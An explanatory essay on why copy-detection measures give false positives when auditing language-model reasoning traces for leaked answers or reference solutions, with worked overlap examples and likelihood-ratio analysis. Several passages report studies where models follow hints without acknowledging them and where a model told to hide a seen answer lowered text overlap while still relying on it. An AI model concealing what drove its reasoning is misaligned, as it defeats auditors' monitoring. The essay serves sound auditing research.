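# False positives in copy detection when independent solutions converge on the same text

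## What copy detection compares and what can make two solutions match

Copy detection compares two texts to decide whether one came from the other. Universities run it on essays and programming homework, and companies that build language models run it on their training data, mainly to find test questions that have leaked in. Most detectors measure how much wording two texts share and flag the pair when the measure passes a cutoff. People can produce the same wording without copying, and a flag on such a text is a false positive. False positives arise easily in mathematics and programming because there are few ways to write a short correct solution.

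A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers collect traces in bulk and train smaller models on them. In *CoTranslator*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this with about 285,000 mathematics problems and described two ways to get a trace. The developer can give the model only the question and discard every attempt that ends in a wrong answer, which may take many attempts on hard problems. Putting the answer or part of a solution in the prompt as a hint, and asking for a trace that arrives at it, takes less compute. Many problems also come with a reference solution, which is a worked solution or piece of code written in advance. A trace is exposed if the prompt contained the answer or the reference solution, and blind otherwise.

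The reasoning in exposed traces can run backwards from the answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that a model trained on exposed traces scored 16.2 points lower on a set of competition problems than the same model trained on blind traces. Every trace in both sets ended with the correct answer, so checking final answers won't find the problem. An auditor who receives traces with no record of the prompts can examine only the wording. If a trace shares text with the reference solution, the auditor has to work out why.

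### The overlap measures, worked by hand

Take the problem "Three times a number plus 5 is 20. Find the number." Suppose two people solve it in separate rooms.

> Solution A
> Let x be the number: 3x + 5 = 20, so 3x = 15.
> Divide by 3 to get x = 5.

> Solution B
> Let x be the number. Then 3x + 5 = 20 and 3x = 15.
> Now divide by 3: x = 5.

To compare the two solutions, we ignore case, commas, colons and full stops, and count each number, sign and "3x" as one word. Each solution then has 22 words.

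An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the simplest measure is the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in the other. The result depends heavily on n. Solution A has 20 runs of three words, and 9 of them occur in B, or 45 percent. For single words the share is 19 out of 22, or 86 percent, and for runs of eight words it is zero.

Developers who screen training data for leaked test questions look for long runs of matching text. The rule for Google's PaLM model counts a test item as contaminated when at least 70 percent of its 8-grams occur in the training data, according to *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI used a shared run of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).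 *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cuts an item into 50-character pieces and computes the share that appears anywhere in a corpus. An item is clean if that share is under 20 percent and dirty if it is 80 percent or more. Solutions A and B would pass all of these tests.

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken stretch that both texts contain. Here two five-word stretches tie for longest, "let x be the number" and "3x + 5 = 20". In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that five words are far too few to show that a model memorised a book, and gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 37 words. The reasoning is that each additional word multiplies the ways the sentence could have continued, so chance matches quickly become less likely as length increases.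 This works well for novels but less well for algebra, where the next symbol is often the only sensible one.

The longest common subsequence is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For A and B, it has 19 words, which is every word in A except "so", "to" and "get".

ROUGE-L turns that count into a score between 0 and 1. Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced it to grade machine-written summaries against human ones. Divide the length of the common subsequence by the length of the reference text to get recall, R, and by the length of the candidate text to get precision, P. The score is then

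F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P),

where β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. Because A and B are equally long, R, P and F all come to 19/22, or 0.86. Nobody copied anything.

The setting of β matters a good deal for traces. In the summarisation contests that Lin describes, β was so large that only recall counted. If solution B appears inside a trace of 2,200 words, the trace's recall against A is still at least 0.86, but its precision cannot exceed 0.01. Recall also rises gradually as a trace gets longer, because a longer text offers more places to find the next word of the reference. An auditor therefore can't learn much from a ROUGE-L of 0.86 without knowing which version of the measure produced it.

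Lin also noted that ROUGE-L scores scattered matches the same as consecutive ones, and proposed a variant, ROUGE-W, that scores consecutive runs higher. With squared weighting, Lin's example, each run counts by the square of its length. The words that A and B share fall into runs of 5, 5, 3, 3 and 3, so the squares add up to 77 and the score is √77/22, or 0.40. A verbatim copy would still score 1. The same innocent pair therefore scores 0.86, 0.45, 0.40 or zero, depending on the measure.

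### What normalisation does to the scores

People who copy often disguise it, so detectors clean up both texts before comparing them. JPlag and MOSS, two widely used detectors for program code, ignore layout, comments and variable names (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026, *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*). Among tools for prose, the ROUGE implementation that Hugging Face distributes ignores capitalization, and TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* by default replaces every character that is not a letter or a digit with a space. This is harmless in a news summary but can destroy meaning in mathematics, where "x = 5" and "x = −5" become the same text.

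A variation on the example shows what this cleaning does. The writer of solution B types the formulas in LaTeX, a mathematical typesetting language that encloses them in dollar signs, and uses n instead of x, so B contains `$3n + 5 = 20$`. A third person copies solution A and disguises it by putting it all in lowercase, adding dollar signs around the formulas and changing x to n. The table gives each text's ROUGE-L score against solution A at each stage of the cleaning.

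| Cleaning so far | Independent solution | Disguised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Commas, colons and full stops removed | 10/22 = 0.45 | 12/22 = 0.55 |
| Also lower-cased | 11/22 = 0.50 | 14/22 = 0.64 |
| Also stripped of LaTeX marks | 15/22 = 0.68 | 18/22 = 0.82 |
| Also with variables renamed to x | 19/22 = 0.86 | 22/22 = 1.00 |

The copy gains ten words and the independent solution gains nine. A cutoff of 0.8 separates the two texts in the third row and flags both in the fourth. A cutoff tuned on one form of the text therefore can't be reused on another, and published similarity scores are hard to compare unless the cleaning steps are known.

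Not every normalisation step raises the similarity score. Deleting the plus and equals signs, as TorchMetrics does, slightly lowers the score of the original A and B, from 19/22 to 15/18, because the signs were among the words they shared. Other steps mostly affect copies. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) tested a normalisation meant to counter the insertion of extra statements into a copied program. On one collection of Java programs, it raised the median JPlag similarity of the copies from about 11 percent to 100 percent, while the median for independently written pairs stayed near 5 percent, probably because independent programs contain little of that padding. Renaming variables is more likely to cause a false positive because it erases a choice that independent writers made differently.

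### Four explanations of a match

A high copy-detection score can have four explanations: the trace copied from its prompt or another solution, both texts drew on a common source, the model recalled the text from training, or the two writers produced matching text independently. For an auditor looking for copied hints, only copying from the hint is a true positive, and all other matches are false positives.

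A model can copy from its prompt, most plainly when the prompt asks it to. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) told a model to repeat passages, and it repeated passages it had never seen in training as reliably as ones it had. A model can also copy from a prompt without sharing a long run of words with it. Cooper and colleagues imagine a prompt with a plot summary in which a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decide late one night to go to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight consecutive words of the invented book, although the prompt shares no run of five words with that sentence. A hint in prose could leak into a trace in the same way. Such a match is a false positive for Cooper and colleagues, who want to know what a model memorised in training, but it is what a hint auditor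 is looking for. Error rates from memorisation research therefore do not transfer directly to an audit of hints.

Even a real match with a hint does not establish how the model used it. Tang and colleagues had a language model label separately whether a trace mentions a supplied answer, whether it uses that answer to skip required work, and whether the derivation stands on its own without it. A trace could include all the required work and quote the hint only as a check at the end. Low word overlap also does not rule out reliance on the answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to conceal the answer it had seen. Word overlap with the answer went down, but the model's choice of each next word came to depend more on the answer.

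Two solutions often match because both took wording from a third text, usually the problem statement. The "5", the "20" and "the number" in solutions A and B all come from the problem statement. A shared answer format can also cause a match. Yang and colleagues show two different questions about group theory that a detector matched because both offered the same four options, "True, True", "False, False" and so on. Peng and colleagues reduce matches caused by the problem statement by deleting from the answer every content word that occurs in the question, then counting how much of the remaining answer appears in the trace.

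Recall from training is harder to exclude, because the source is not in the prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a public benchmark, and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6 percent of cases. A model that knows the problems this well may also know the published solutions, and could write one out without a hint in the prompt. On LiveMathBench, then newly released, the same model completed no problems exactly. It still scored about 0.33 on ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap with a maximum of 1, and Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different company, scored 0.32. About a third of the maximum score can therefore come from guessing the rest of a problem from its beginning, with no sign of recall.

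In independent convergence, two writers produce the same text without either seeing the other's, as with solutions A and B. This happens even on open-ended tasks. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, and that two Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page. The motto is the weaker example because models from one developer may well share training data, so both could have recalled it. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still passed the original study's 0.8 similarity threshold. That objection is as useful to an auditor as the original finding, because a trace and a reference solution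 always answer the same prompt.

Moumoula and colleagues found the same thing in program code, with better controls. They had AI agents rewrite six open-source projects with the original code at hand, then wrote their own versions from a specification and a set of tests. Comparing which of the original's outside libraries each version used distinguished the rewrites from the independent versions no better than chance, because the task itself called for those libraries. The agents' rewrites used 54 percent of the originals' libraries, far more than unrelated projects did, but the independent versions often used as many.

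A single set of matches can also include both recall and convergence. Cooper and colleagues gave the model OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so about 24 percent as often for passages outside its training data as for passages inside it. Roughly a quarter of what looked like recall was therefore ordinary predictability, and it was impossible to tell from any single match which of the two had produced it.

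## When a match is evidence of copying

Suppose an auditor finds the same passage in a trace and in a reference solution, and concludes that the model copied it. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The passage occurs in both texts.
2. A writer who had not seen the reference solution would rarely have produced the passage.
3. No common source, such as the problem statement, supplied it to both writers.
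4. Copying is not too rare among such traces to begin with.

Courts consider a similar list of explanations in copyright cases. The 11th Circuit (1986), a US federal appeals court, said that similarity between two songs can replace proof of access only if it rules out coincidence, independent creation and a common source. A music expert had testified that an average listener would take the two songs for the same one, but the court did not think that was enough.

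### How each premise can fail

A detector may report a match between passages that differ if it erased the difference, such as a minus sign, when cleaning the texts. An auditor can catch this by reading both passages in their original form.

Programmers often produce the same code without seeing each other's work. *The Remarkable Role of Similarity in Redundancy-based Program Repair* (2018) cites a study by Gabel and Su, who found that software lacks uniqueness at lengths of one to seven lines. Language models also produce code that matches functions they were not trained on. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared a model trained on a set of Python functions with a reference model that was not trained on them. The trained model completed 1.6 percent of the functions almost verbatim, compared with 1.2 percent for the reference model.

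Shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) looks for copying between data sources that report the same facts. Its worked example has 50 possible false values, and agreement on one of them multiplies the odds of copying by about 49. For two sources that are each right 90 percent of the time, the same formula multiplies the odds by only about 1.1 when they agree on a true value. A misprint that a trace shares with its reference solution is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct equation.

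Common sources are easy to miss. Campbell, in *Busting myths*, a page published by the plagiarism-software company Turnitin, warns that the source named in a similarity report may not be the one the writer used, since the same text often appears in many places. Even when the common source is known, its wording is hard to exclude. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gave language models the titles and abstracts of published papers and had them write their own papers. It then looked for runs of 8 and 13 words that each generated paper shared with the body of the original, excluding runs that also occurred in the abstract. As a baseline for chance, it made the same comparison with an unrelated paper. GPT-4o's papers still overlapped slightly more with the originals, probably because the originals' PDF text had different line breaks and hyphenation, so near-copies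 of the abstract passed the filter.

Finally, copying can be so rare that most matches have another cause. Suppose an uncopied trace has a one in a thousand chance of matching its reference solution. Among 10,000 uncopied traces, about ten will match. If the batch also contains two copied traces that match, roughly ten of the twelve flags are wrong, even though any single uncopied trace was very unlikely to match.

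### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule combines the premises in one calculation. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 5 percent is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19:

odds of copying after the match = odds of copying before the match × P(match | copied) / P(match | not copied)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the match is if the text was copied than if it was not. A ratio above 1 supports copying, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Forensic scientists use the same framework for disputed authorship, and *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes the scientist's job as estimating the ratio.

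A match is not evidence of copying if it is equally likely with or without copying, which is a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. This is the case when an auditor searches filtered mathematics traces for the correct answer anywhere in the text. Every trace that passed the filter ends with that answer, so the search succeeds whether or not the prompt contained it. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that such matches are not evidence, however many one collects.

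The denominator of the likelihood ratio has to include every way of arriving at the passage without copying. Suppose independent writers would produce a passage by coincidence one time in a thousand, but 10 percent of them quote it from the problem statement. An uncopied trace then contains the passage about 10 percent of the time, so the ratio is at most about 10, even though coincidence is rare.

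Copyright law has made a similar trade-off between prior odds and similarity. Under the "inverse ratio rule", strong proof that a defendant had access to a work reduced the similarity that the plaintiff had to show, and vice versa. The 9th Circuit abandoned the rule in 2020, in a case against Led Zeppelin. Balganesh and Menell (2022) argue in *Proving Copying* that this was a mistake, because access and similarity both bear on whether copying happened, and strength in one can offset weakness in the other. Their argument is consistent with Bayes' rule, which also explains why some courts found it absurd that a case could go forward on access alone. Access raises the prior odds, but a similarity with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. For example, if a model has the reference solution in its prompt and writes "3x = 15", the equation is not evidence that it copied.

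### Why length does not settle the matter

Longer matches are usually better evidence. According to Campbell, the likelihood that a 16-word match is "just a coincidence" is less than one in a trillion, but this depends on how predictable the words are. The chance that a writer who has started a passage the same way as another writer will also finish it the same way is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it. For 16 words, that chance is about one in a trillion if each word has a probability of about 18 percent, but about 19 percent if each has a probability of 90 percent.

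The table shows the same calculation for longer runs. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the figure for 50 tokens at 90 percent.

| Probability of each token | Chance of the same 20 tokens | Chance of the same 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 29 billion | about 1 in 10²⁶ |

Reasoning traces contain a lot of very predictable text. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had the model Qwen3-8B solve competition mathematics problems and measured the entropy of more than a million tokens. Entropy is a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

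H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over every token the model could write next. It is zero if one token is certain. For 50.64 percent of the tokens, the entropy was below 0.01, which implies that the likeliest token had a probability above 99.8 percent. Fifty such tokens in a row would recur more than 90 percent of the time. Parts of mathematical expressions and fragments of source code were among the most predictable tokens.

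Most of the uncertainty was in words like "suppose", "however" and "since", where the reasoning can go in several directions. Only 20 percent of tokens had an entropy above 0.672, which is about the uncertainty of a 60–40 choice between two words. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) similarly found that the most predictable 60 percent of tokens contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

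A match is stronger evidence of copying when the passage contains more real choices. If a run of 50 tokens has ten 60–40 choices and the writer takes the likelier option each time, the run recurs about 0.6 percent of the time. A run of algebra of the same length may contain no such choices. These entropies, however, describe a model predicting its own text. A person who writes a reference solution will often choose differently, so a blind trace should match it less often than the entropies suggest.

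In ordinary prose, a longer match is much stronger evidence of copying. In the Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues, lengthening the continuations from 10 to 50 tokens widened the gap between passages inside and outside the training data from fourfold to about eighteenfold.

### Why overlapping n-grams are not separate evidence

If two texts share a run of 20 words, a detector that counts 8-grams will report 13 matches, because the run contains 13 overlapping sequences of eight words. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of these matches as if they were independent would overstate the evidence of copying.

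As *Phantom Evidence* explains, likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the observations are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Overlapping n-grams are far from independent. If one 8-gram matches, the next needs only one more word to match, because the two share seven words.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of overlapping n-grams can greatly overstate the evidence of copying. Suppose two texts share a 20-word passage, each word has a probability of 0.9 given the words before it, and a copied text always contains the passage. An independent writer would produce the passage about 12 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 8. Multiplying the ratios of the passage's 13 overlapping 8-grams gives about 57,000, because it counts most words several times.

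Solutions A and B from the worked example, for instance, share nine 3-grams, but these come from just five stretches of text. Even those five are not independent, because anyone who writes "3x + 5 = 20" will very probably write "3x = 15" next. An auditor should therefore use a single estimate of how often independent solvers produce the whole set of matches.

Cooper makes a related objection to a study that measured how much of a book a language model had memorised. The study generated 100 outputs for each excerpt, collected every run of at least five words that matched the book, and reported the share of the book that these runs covered. In 24 of its 243 results, coverage was between 20 and 51 percent although no single output shared more than 20 consecutive words with its own excerpt. Cooper thinks pooling many weak matches can be legitimate, but only after applying the same procedure to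 texts the model can't have memorised, which the study did not do.

### Blind and exposed traces from the same model

Estimating a likelihood ratio for reasoning traces requires exposed and blind traces that are otherwise alike. In their study of training data, Lee and colleagues produced such pairs by giving Qwen3-8B a set of mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt asked the model to solve the problem, and the other also gave the correct answer and asked for the reasoning that reaches it. The model made two attempts at each problem under each prompt, and the researchers kept the first that ended in the correct answer. They then kept only the 935 problems that the model had solved under both prompts. The two sets of traces were therefore generated and filtered in the same way, except for the prompt.

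The researchers next trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of traces and tested both on MATH-500. Averaged over three training runs, the copy trained on blind traces scored 95.1 percent and the copy trained on exposed traces scored 78.9 percent, which gives the 16.2-point penalty. Exposed traces tended to be shorter, so the researchers also cut each blind trace to the length of its exposed counterpart and trained on the shortened traces. The score was 95.0 percent, so length does not explain the penalty.

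The correct answer first appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4 percent of exposed traces, compared with 26.6 percent of blind ones. These early statements seem to cause much of the harm. A model trained only on the 438 exposed traces that stated the answer early scored 29.8 points lower than one trained on blind traces of the same problems. Deleting only the line where each of those exposed traces first gave the answer recovered 24.6 of those points.

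Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with MBPP, a public set of short Python exercises. Here the exposed prompt contained the reference solution, and the filter kept traces whose code passed all the tests. That left 379 problems with both a blind and an exposed trace. Training on the exposed traces lowered scores on a related coding test by 9.5 points. The reasoning contained a verbatim fragment of the reference solution in 12.2 percent of blind traces and 92.1 percent of exposed ones. In the first fifth of the reasoning, the figures were 1.3 and 13.0 percent.

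The definition that accompanies these rates gives no minimum fragment length. A single keyword such as "return" can't count as a fragment, since nearly every blind trace would then qualify. But a ten-character minimum would produce a very different blind rate from a full-line minimum, so an auditor can't assume that another detector's false-positive rate is also 12.2 percent.

### How many flags would be right

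Dividing the exposed rate by the blind rate gives the likelihood ratio for exposure. The last two columns of the table show what share of flagged traces would be exposed if 5 percent of the batch were exposed, and if 46 percent were.

| What the auditor flags | Exposed | Blind | Likelihood ratio | Right, if 5% exposed | Right, if 46% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: answer in first fifth | 47.4% | 26.6% | 1.8 | 9% | 60% |
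| Mathematics: answer in first twentieth | 41.9% | 13.3% | 3.2 | 14% | 73% |
| Code: fragment anywhere | 92.1% | 12.2% | 7.5 | 28% | 86% |
| Code: fragment in first fifth | 13.0% | 1.3% | 10 | 34% | 89% |

If 500 of 10,000 code traces are exposed, a search for a fragment anywhere in a trace flags about 460 of them and about 1,160 of the 9,500 blind traces. The search finds about 92 percent of the exposed traces, but only 28 percent of its flags are correct. Most of the flags fall on blind traces because there are 19 times as many of them.

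Searching only the first fifth of the reasoning raises the share of correct flags to 34 percent but misses 87 percent of the exposed traces. The ratio of 10 is also rather uncertain, because only about five of the 379 blind traces (1.3 percent) contained an early fragment. Three more would have lowered the ratio to about 6.

Searching for a fragment anywhere is more useful for clearing traces. Only 7.9 percent of exposed traces contain no fragment, compared with 87.8 percent of blind ones. Finding none therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.09 and reduces a 5 percent probability of exposure to about 0.5 percent.

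The 46 percent figure comes from another experiment by Lee and colleagues, which imitated developers' common practice of giving the model the answer only for problems it has failed to solve blind. Of the resulting mathematics traces, 45.8 percent were exposed. At that rate, even the weakest sign in the table is right more often than not, if the ratios still hold. They may not, because Lee and colleagues measured them on problems that the model could also solve blind.

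The ratios also vary between models. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, exposed traces were no more likely than blind ones to state the answer early, so an early answer from that model is not evidence of exposure. Training the model on its own exposed traces lowered its score by only 1.2 points. Across the eight models that Lee and colleagues tested, the increase in early answers and the drop in score from this training had a correlation of 0.96.

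### Exposure, copying and the effect of the problem

A correct flag in the table means only that the prompt contained the answer or the reference solution. The model may not have copied it, because some exposed traces would have contained the same text anyway. If fragments appear independently in exposed traces as often as they do in blind ones, 12.2 of the 92.1 percentage points would have occurred without exposure, and about 87 percent of the fragments found in exposed code traces are due to exposure. For early answers in mathematics the share is only 44 percent, so an early answer in an exposed trace is more likely than not to have another explanation.

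More than half of the exposed mathematics traces did not state the answer in their first fifth, but the hint seems to have affected these traces too. A model trained on them scored 8.6 points lower than one trained on blind traces of the same problems.

Some fragments in the coding experiment's blind traces may have been recalled from training. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) examines MBPP and another public benchmark, and suggests that training on the benchmark data is the simplest explanation for inflated scores. If Qwen3-8B had seen MBPP's solutions, the blind rate of 12.2 percent overstates how often independent solvers would write the same code. On new, unpublished problems, the rate could be lower and a match would be better evidence of copying. An audit of traces on MBPP itself should include recall in the denominator, because recall produces false positives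 in that audit.

The larger difficulty is that the signal depends heavily on the problem. Lee and colleagues divided their 935 mathematics problems by whether the exposed trace stated the answer early or late. Among the blind traces, 48.9 percent answered early on the problems where the exposed trace had done so, compared with only 6.0 percent on the rest. The model evidently answers some problems early with or without a hint.

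The rate at which blind traces state the answer early limits how strongly an early answer can indicate copying on a given problem. If blind traces do so 48.9 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed about 2, even if every exposed trace states the answer early. If the blind rate is 6.0 percent, the ratio could be as high as about 17. The overall ratio of 1.8 averages over both kinds of problem, so an auditor who applies it to a single trace may greatly overstate or understate the evidence.

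When developers give hints only for the problems that a model fails, differences in difficulty could mislead the auditor. The blind traces then come from easier problems, where early answers are probably common, and the exposed traces come from harder ones. Flagging early answers would partly pick out easy problems, which the model solved without help. Comparing each suspect trace with blind traces of the same problem avoids this, though the hardest problems may have no correct blind traces.

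## Restated problems and shared mathematical notation

Solutions often begin by repeating the facts of the problem. Language models do this so regularly that researchers who label the steps of reasoning traces give it its own category. In *ReTrace* (2025), a tool for displaying traces, "Rephrase" belongs to the opening phase, before any solving. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) has a "Restatement" label. According to its guidelines, phrases like "the problem" and "already stated" are strong signs of restatement, but a model may restate something without them. If a reference solution also repeats these facts, it will match the trace because both draw on the problem statement.

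The auditor normally has the problem statement, so the obvious remedy is to ignore every shared n-gram that also occurs in it.

### Subtracting the problem statement

Take a short problem, its reference solution and a blind trace.

> Problem
> A rectangular garden is 3 m longer than it is wide. Its area is 40 square metres. Find its width.

> Reference solution
> The garden is 3 m longer than it is wide and its area is 40 square metres. Let w be the width. Then w² + 3w = 40, so w = 5.

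> Blind trace
> We are told that the garden is 3 m longer than it is wide. Its area is 40 square metres. If the width is w, then w² + 3w = 40. The positive root is w = 5.

With words counted as in the earlier example, the trace has 36 three-word runs, and 17 of them occur in the reference solution. Eleven of those 17 also occur in the problem statement. Removing those 11 leaves six: four from "then w² + 3w = 40", plus "w = 5" and "the garden is".

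The last of these is an accident. Both writers replaced "a rectangular garden" with "the garden", so the run isn't in the problem statement word for word. The effect is worse with longer runs. The two texts share three eight-word runs, and subtraction removes only two. The third, "the garden is 3 m longer than it", remains although seven of its eight words come from the problem. In the study of model-written papers described earlier, line breaks and hyphens let near-copies of abstracts through in the same way. An auditor can avoid most of this by cutting the borrowed stretches out of both texts before forming n-grams.

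Subtraction also misses givens that both writers reworded. If both had written "the length is the width plus 3", the whole phrase would have remained, because the problem never mentions a length. The equation w² + 3w = 40 also rewords the problem, by putting the two facts about the garden into symbols. *Taxonomy of Mathematical Plagiarism* (Satpute, Greiner-Petter and colleagues, 2024) lists converting words into formulas as one of seven ways mathematical papers rework earlier material, and anyone who solves a word problem does the same to the problem statement.

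Substituted values cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a problem defines f(x) = x² + 3x and asks for f(5). Two independent solvers may both write "25 + 15 = 40", and none of those numbers occurs in the problem.

An auditor should subtract only the problem statement. The prompt of an exposed trace also contains the hint, so subtracting the whole prompt would delete the evidence of copying.

### Phrases that seem to refer to a hint

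Some hint detectors search the trace for phrases such as "the hint" or "the expected answer" instead of comparing it with another text. Restatement causes false positives here too, because a model may introduce a fact given in the problem and a supplied answer in the same words.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, came across this while collecting traces that follow a hint without mentioning it. They took mathematics problems that a model had got wrong and asked them again, adding that the user thought the answer was a particular value but wasn't sure. The hinted answer was always correct. They kept a trace if the model switched to that answer and its reasoning matched none of a list of patterns such as "hint", "suggested answer" and "the user". They then checked all the kept traces with a keyword scan. The matches were restatements of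 the problem, such as "we are told that", and sentences that used "you" in a general sense.

Angdembay and colleagues looked at the matches, so the false alarms did no harm. An automatic detector with the same keywords would have flagged those traces. They don't report how many matches they found, so we know from the scan that the error happens, but not how often.

*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an automatic detector of this kind, with seven groups of patterns. A match in any group counts as acknowledging a hint. One pattern is "it is stated that", which introduces a given fact at least as naturally as a hint. Another group matches phrases like "verify against" within 120 characters of words like "given", so a trace that verifies its result against the given equation would match. The detector also matches "teacher" and "professor".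 These words appear in word problems, which make up GSM-Hard, one of the two problem sets used with the detector, but the paper includes them on the grounds that they don't naturally appear in mathematical reasoning.

The detector avoids some innocent matches by ignoring "according to the formula" and by searching for the hinted value only when the hint is wrong, since a correct value would probably appear anyway. An auditor of training data can rarely rely on wrong hints, because developers usually discard traces with wrong answers.

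In a manual check of 50 flagged traces, the detector's precision was above 95 percent. But every prompt in that test contained a hint, so the figure does not measure how often the detector flags blind traces. Suppose it flagged 60 percent of exposed traces and 2 percent of blind ones. In a batch where 5 percent of traces are exposed, about 39 percent of its flags would be false positives.

Matching on single keywords is even riskier. The keyword lists in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) include "pattern", "sequence", "source" and "consistent", and one occurrence anywhere in the text is enough to count as acknowledging the hint. When the hint is a visual pattern, any solution that mentions an arithmetic sequence therefore counts.

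Checking the words after the phrase would remove many of these errors. "We are told that the garden is 3 m longer" is a restatement because it continues with a fact from the problem statement, unlike "We are told that the answer is 5". The second hint Angdembay and colleagues tried was a note that the answer key listed a certain answer, and four of the resulting traces mentioned "the given answer". Those were real references to the hint, and only the noun distinguishes them from "the given equation".

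Even a phrase detector with no false positives can miss nearly all copying. With their first hint, Angdembay and colleagues kept 255 traces that switched to the hinted answer and rejected only three, about 1 percent of the total, for mentioning the hint. Some of the 255 probably switched by luck, because Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models, solved 59 percent of its share of these problems on another try without a hint. Other models mention hints far more often. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 traces in which reasoning models had switched to a wrong hinted answer, and used a list of 38 patterns to find references to the hint in 74.4 percent of them. In the companion study that produced the traces, *Lie to Me* (2026), a keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of reasoning traces, averaged over 12 models, but in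 only about 28.6 percent of final answers, so an auditor who receives only the answers would miss most of the references.

A model that restates the prompt may also restate a hint contained in it. Young's data include 2,034 traces with a hint that appealed to someone's opinion. A detector that combined the patterns with a panel of language models flagged 1,978 of these as acknowledging the hint. Young also used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and in 883 of the flagged traces it judged that the hint had not. All 883 flags are still correct for an auditor who wants to know whether the prompt contained a hint, but they are much weaker evidence that the model relied on it.

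### How often formulas recur

After the auditor subtracts the problem statement's text, most of what the garden solutions still share is an equation in w. The statement doesn't contain w, but English-speaking solvers often use it for a width, just as they use n for an integer and x for an unknown. Such conventions are a second source of shared text, and the auditor can't subtract them because no single document contains them.

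Greiner-Petter, Schubotz and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Mathematical Objects of Interest*, measured how strong the conventions are. They took 841,008 papers from arXiv, a public archive of research papers, and split every formula into its parts, so that f(x) also yields f, x and (x). This gave 2.5 billion expressions, 350 million of them distinct. They did the same for abstracts and reviews in zbMATH, a reviewing service for mathematics. The five most common single letters on arXiv were n, i, x, t and k, well ahead of the rest, and (x) and (t) each appeared almost six million times.

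In both collections the frequencies fell off roughly as

f(r) ∝ 1 / (r + 15.82)^1.3,

where r is an expression's rank, with 1 for the commonest. By this formula, the commonest expression occurs about 200 times as often as the thousandth and 1.6 million times as often as the millionth. A detector that gives every shared expression the same weight will therefore mostly count conventions. Greiner-Petter and colleagues raise the question of whether a plagiarism detector should score a repeated f(x) differently from a repeated Ξ(x).

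Search engines have a standard way to do this, the inverse document frequency:

IDF = log((N − n + ½) / (n + ½)),

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the expression. E = mc² occurs in 376 of the arXiv papers, or about one in 2,200, so its weight is 7.7 with natural logarithms. An expression found in a single paper would get 13.2.

The weight is simply related to the likelihood ratio. If a copied text always contains the expression, and an independent writer uses it as often as the average arXiv paper does, the likelihood ratio for E = mc² is about 2,200, and its logarithm is 7.7. The second assumption is badly wrong for solutions to an assigned problem. If the problem asks for the energy equivalent of a given mass, nearly every solver will write E = mc², and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An auditor needs to know how often people write the formula when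 solving this problem, and a count over all of arXiv doesn't measure that.

Counts within a topic are a better guide to shared notation. The most common simple expressions were similar in the two collections, but the more complex ones differed. SU(2), a symmetry group from physics, was prominent on arXiv, and G = (V, E), the usual notation for a graph, was prominent on zbMATH. Complex expressions can be standard within a field, so complexity alone is a poor sign of copying. Greiner-Petter and colleagues found that one of the most complex expressions that occurred in three arXiv papers, an inequality with many nested sums, was established notation for a generalised Hardy–Littlewood inequality. The three papers also had an author in common. Without this context, the match would look like a strong lead to a plagiarism investigator.

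### How notation produces false matches

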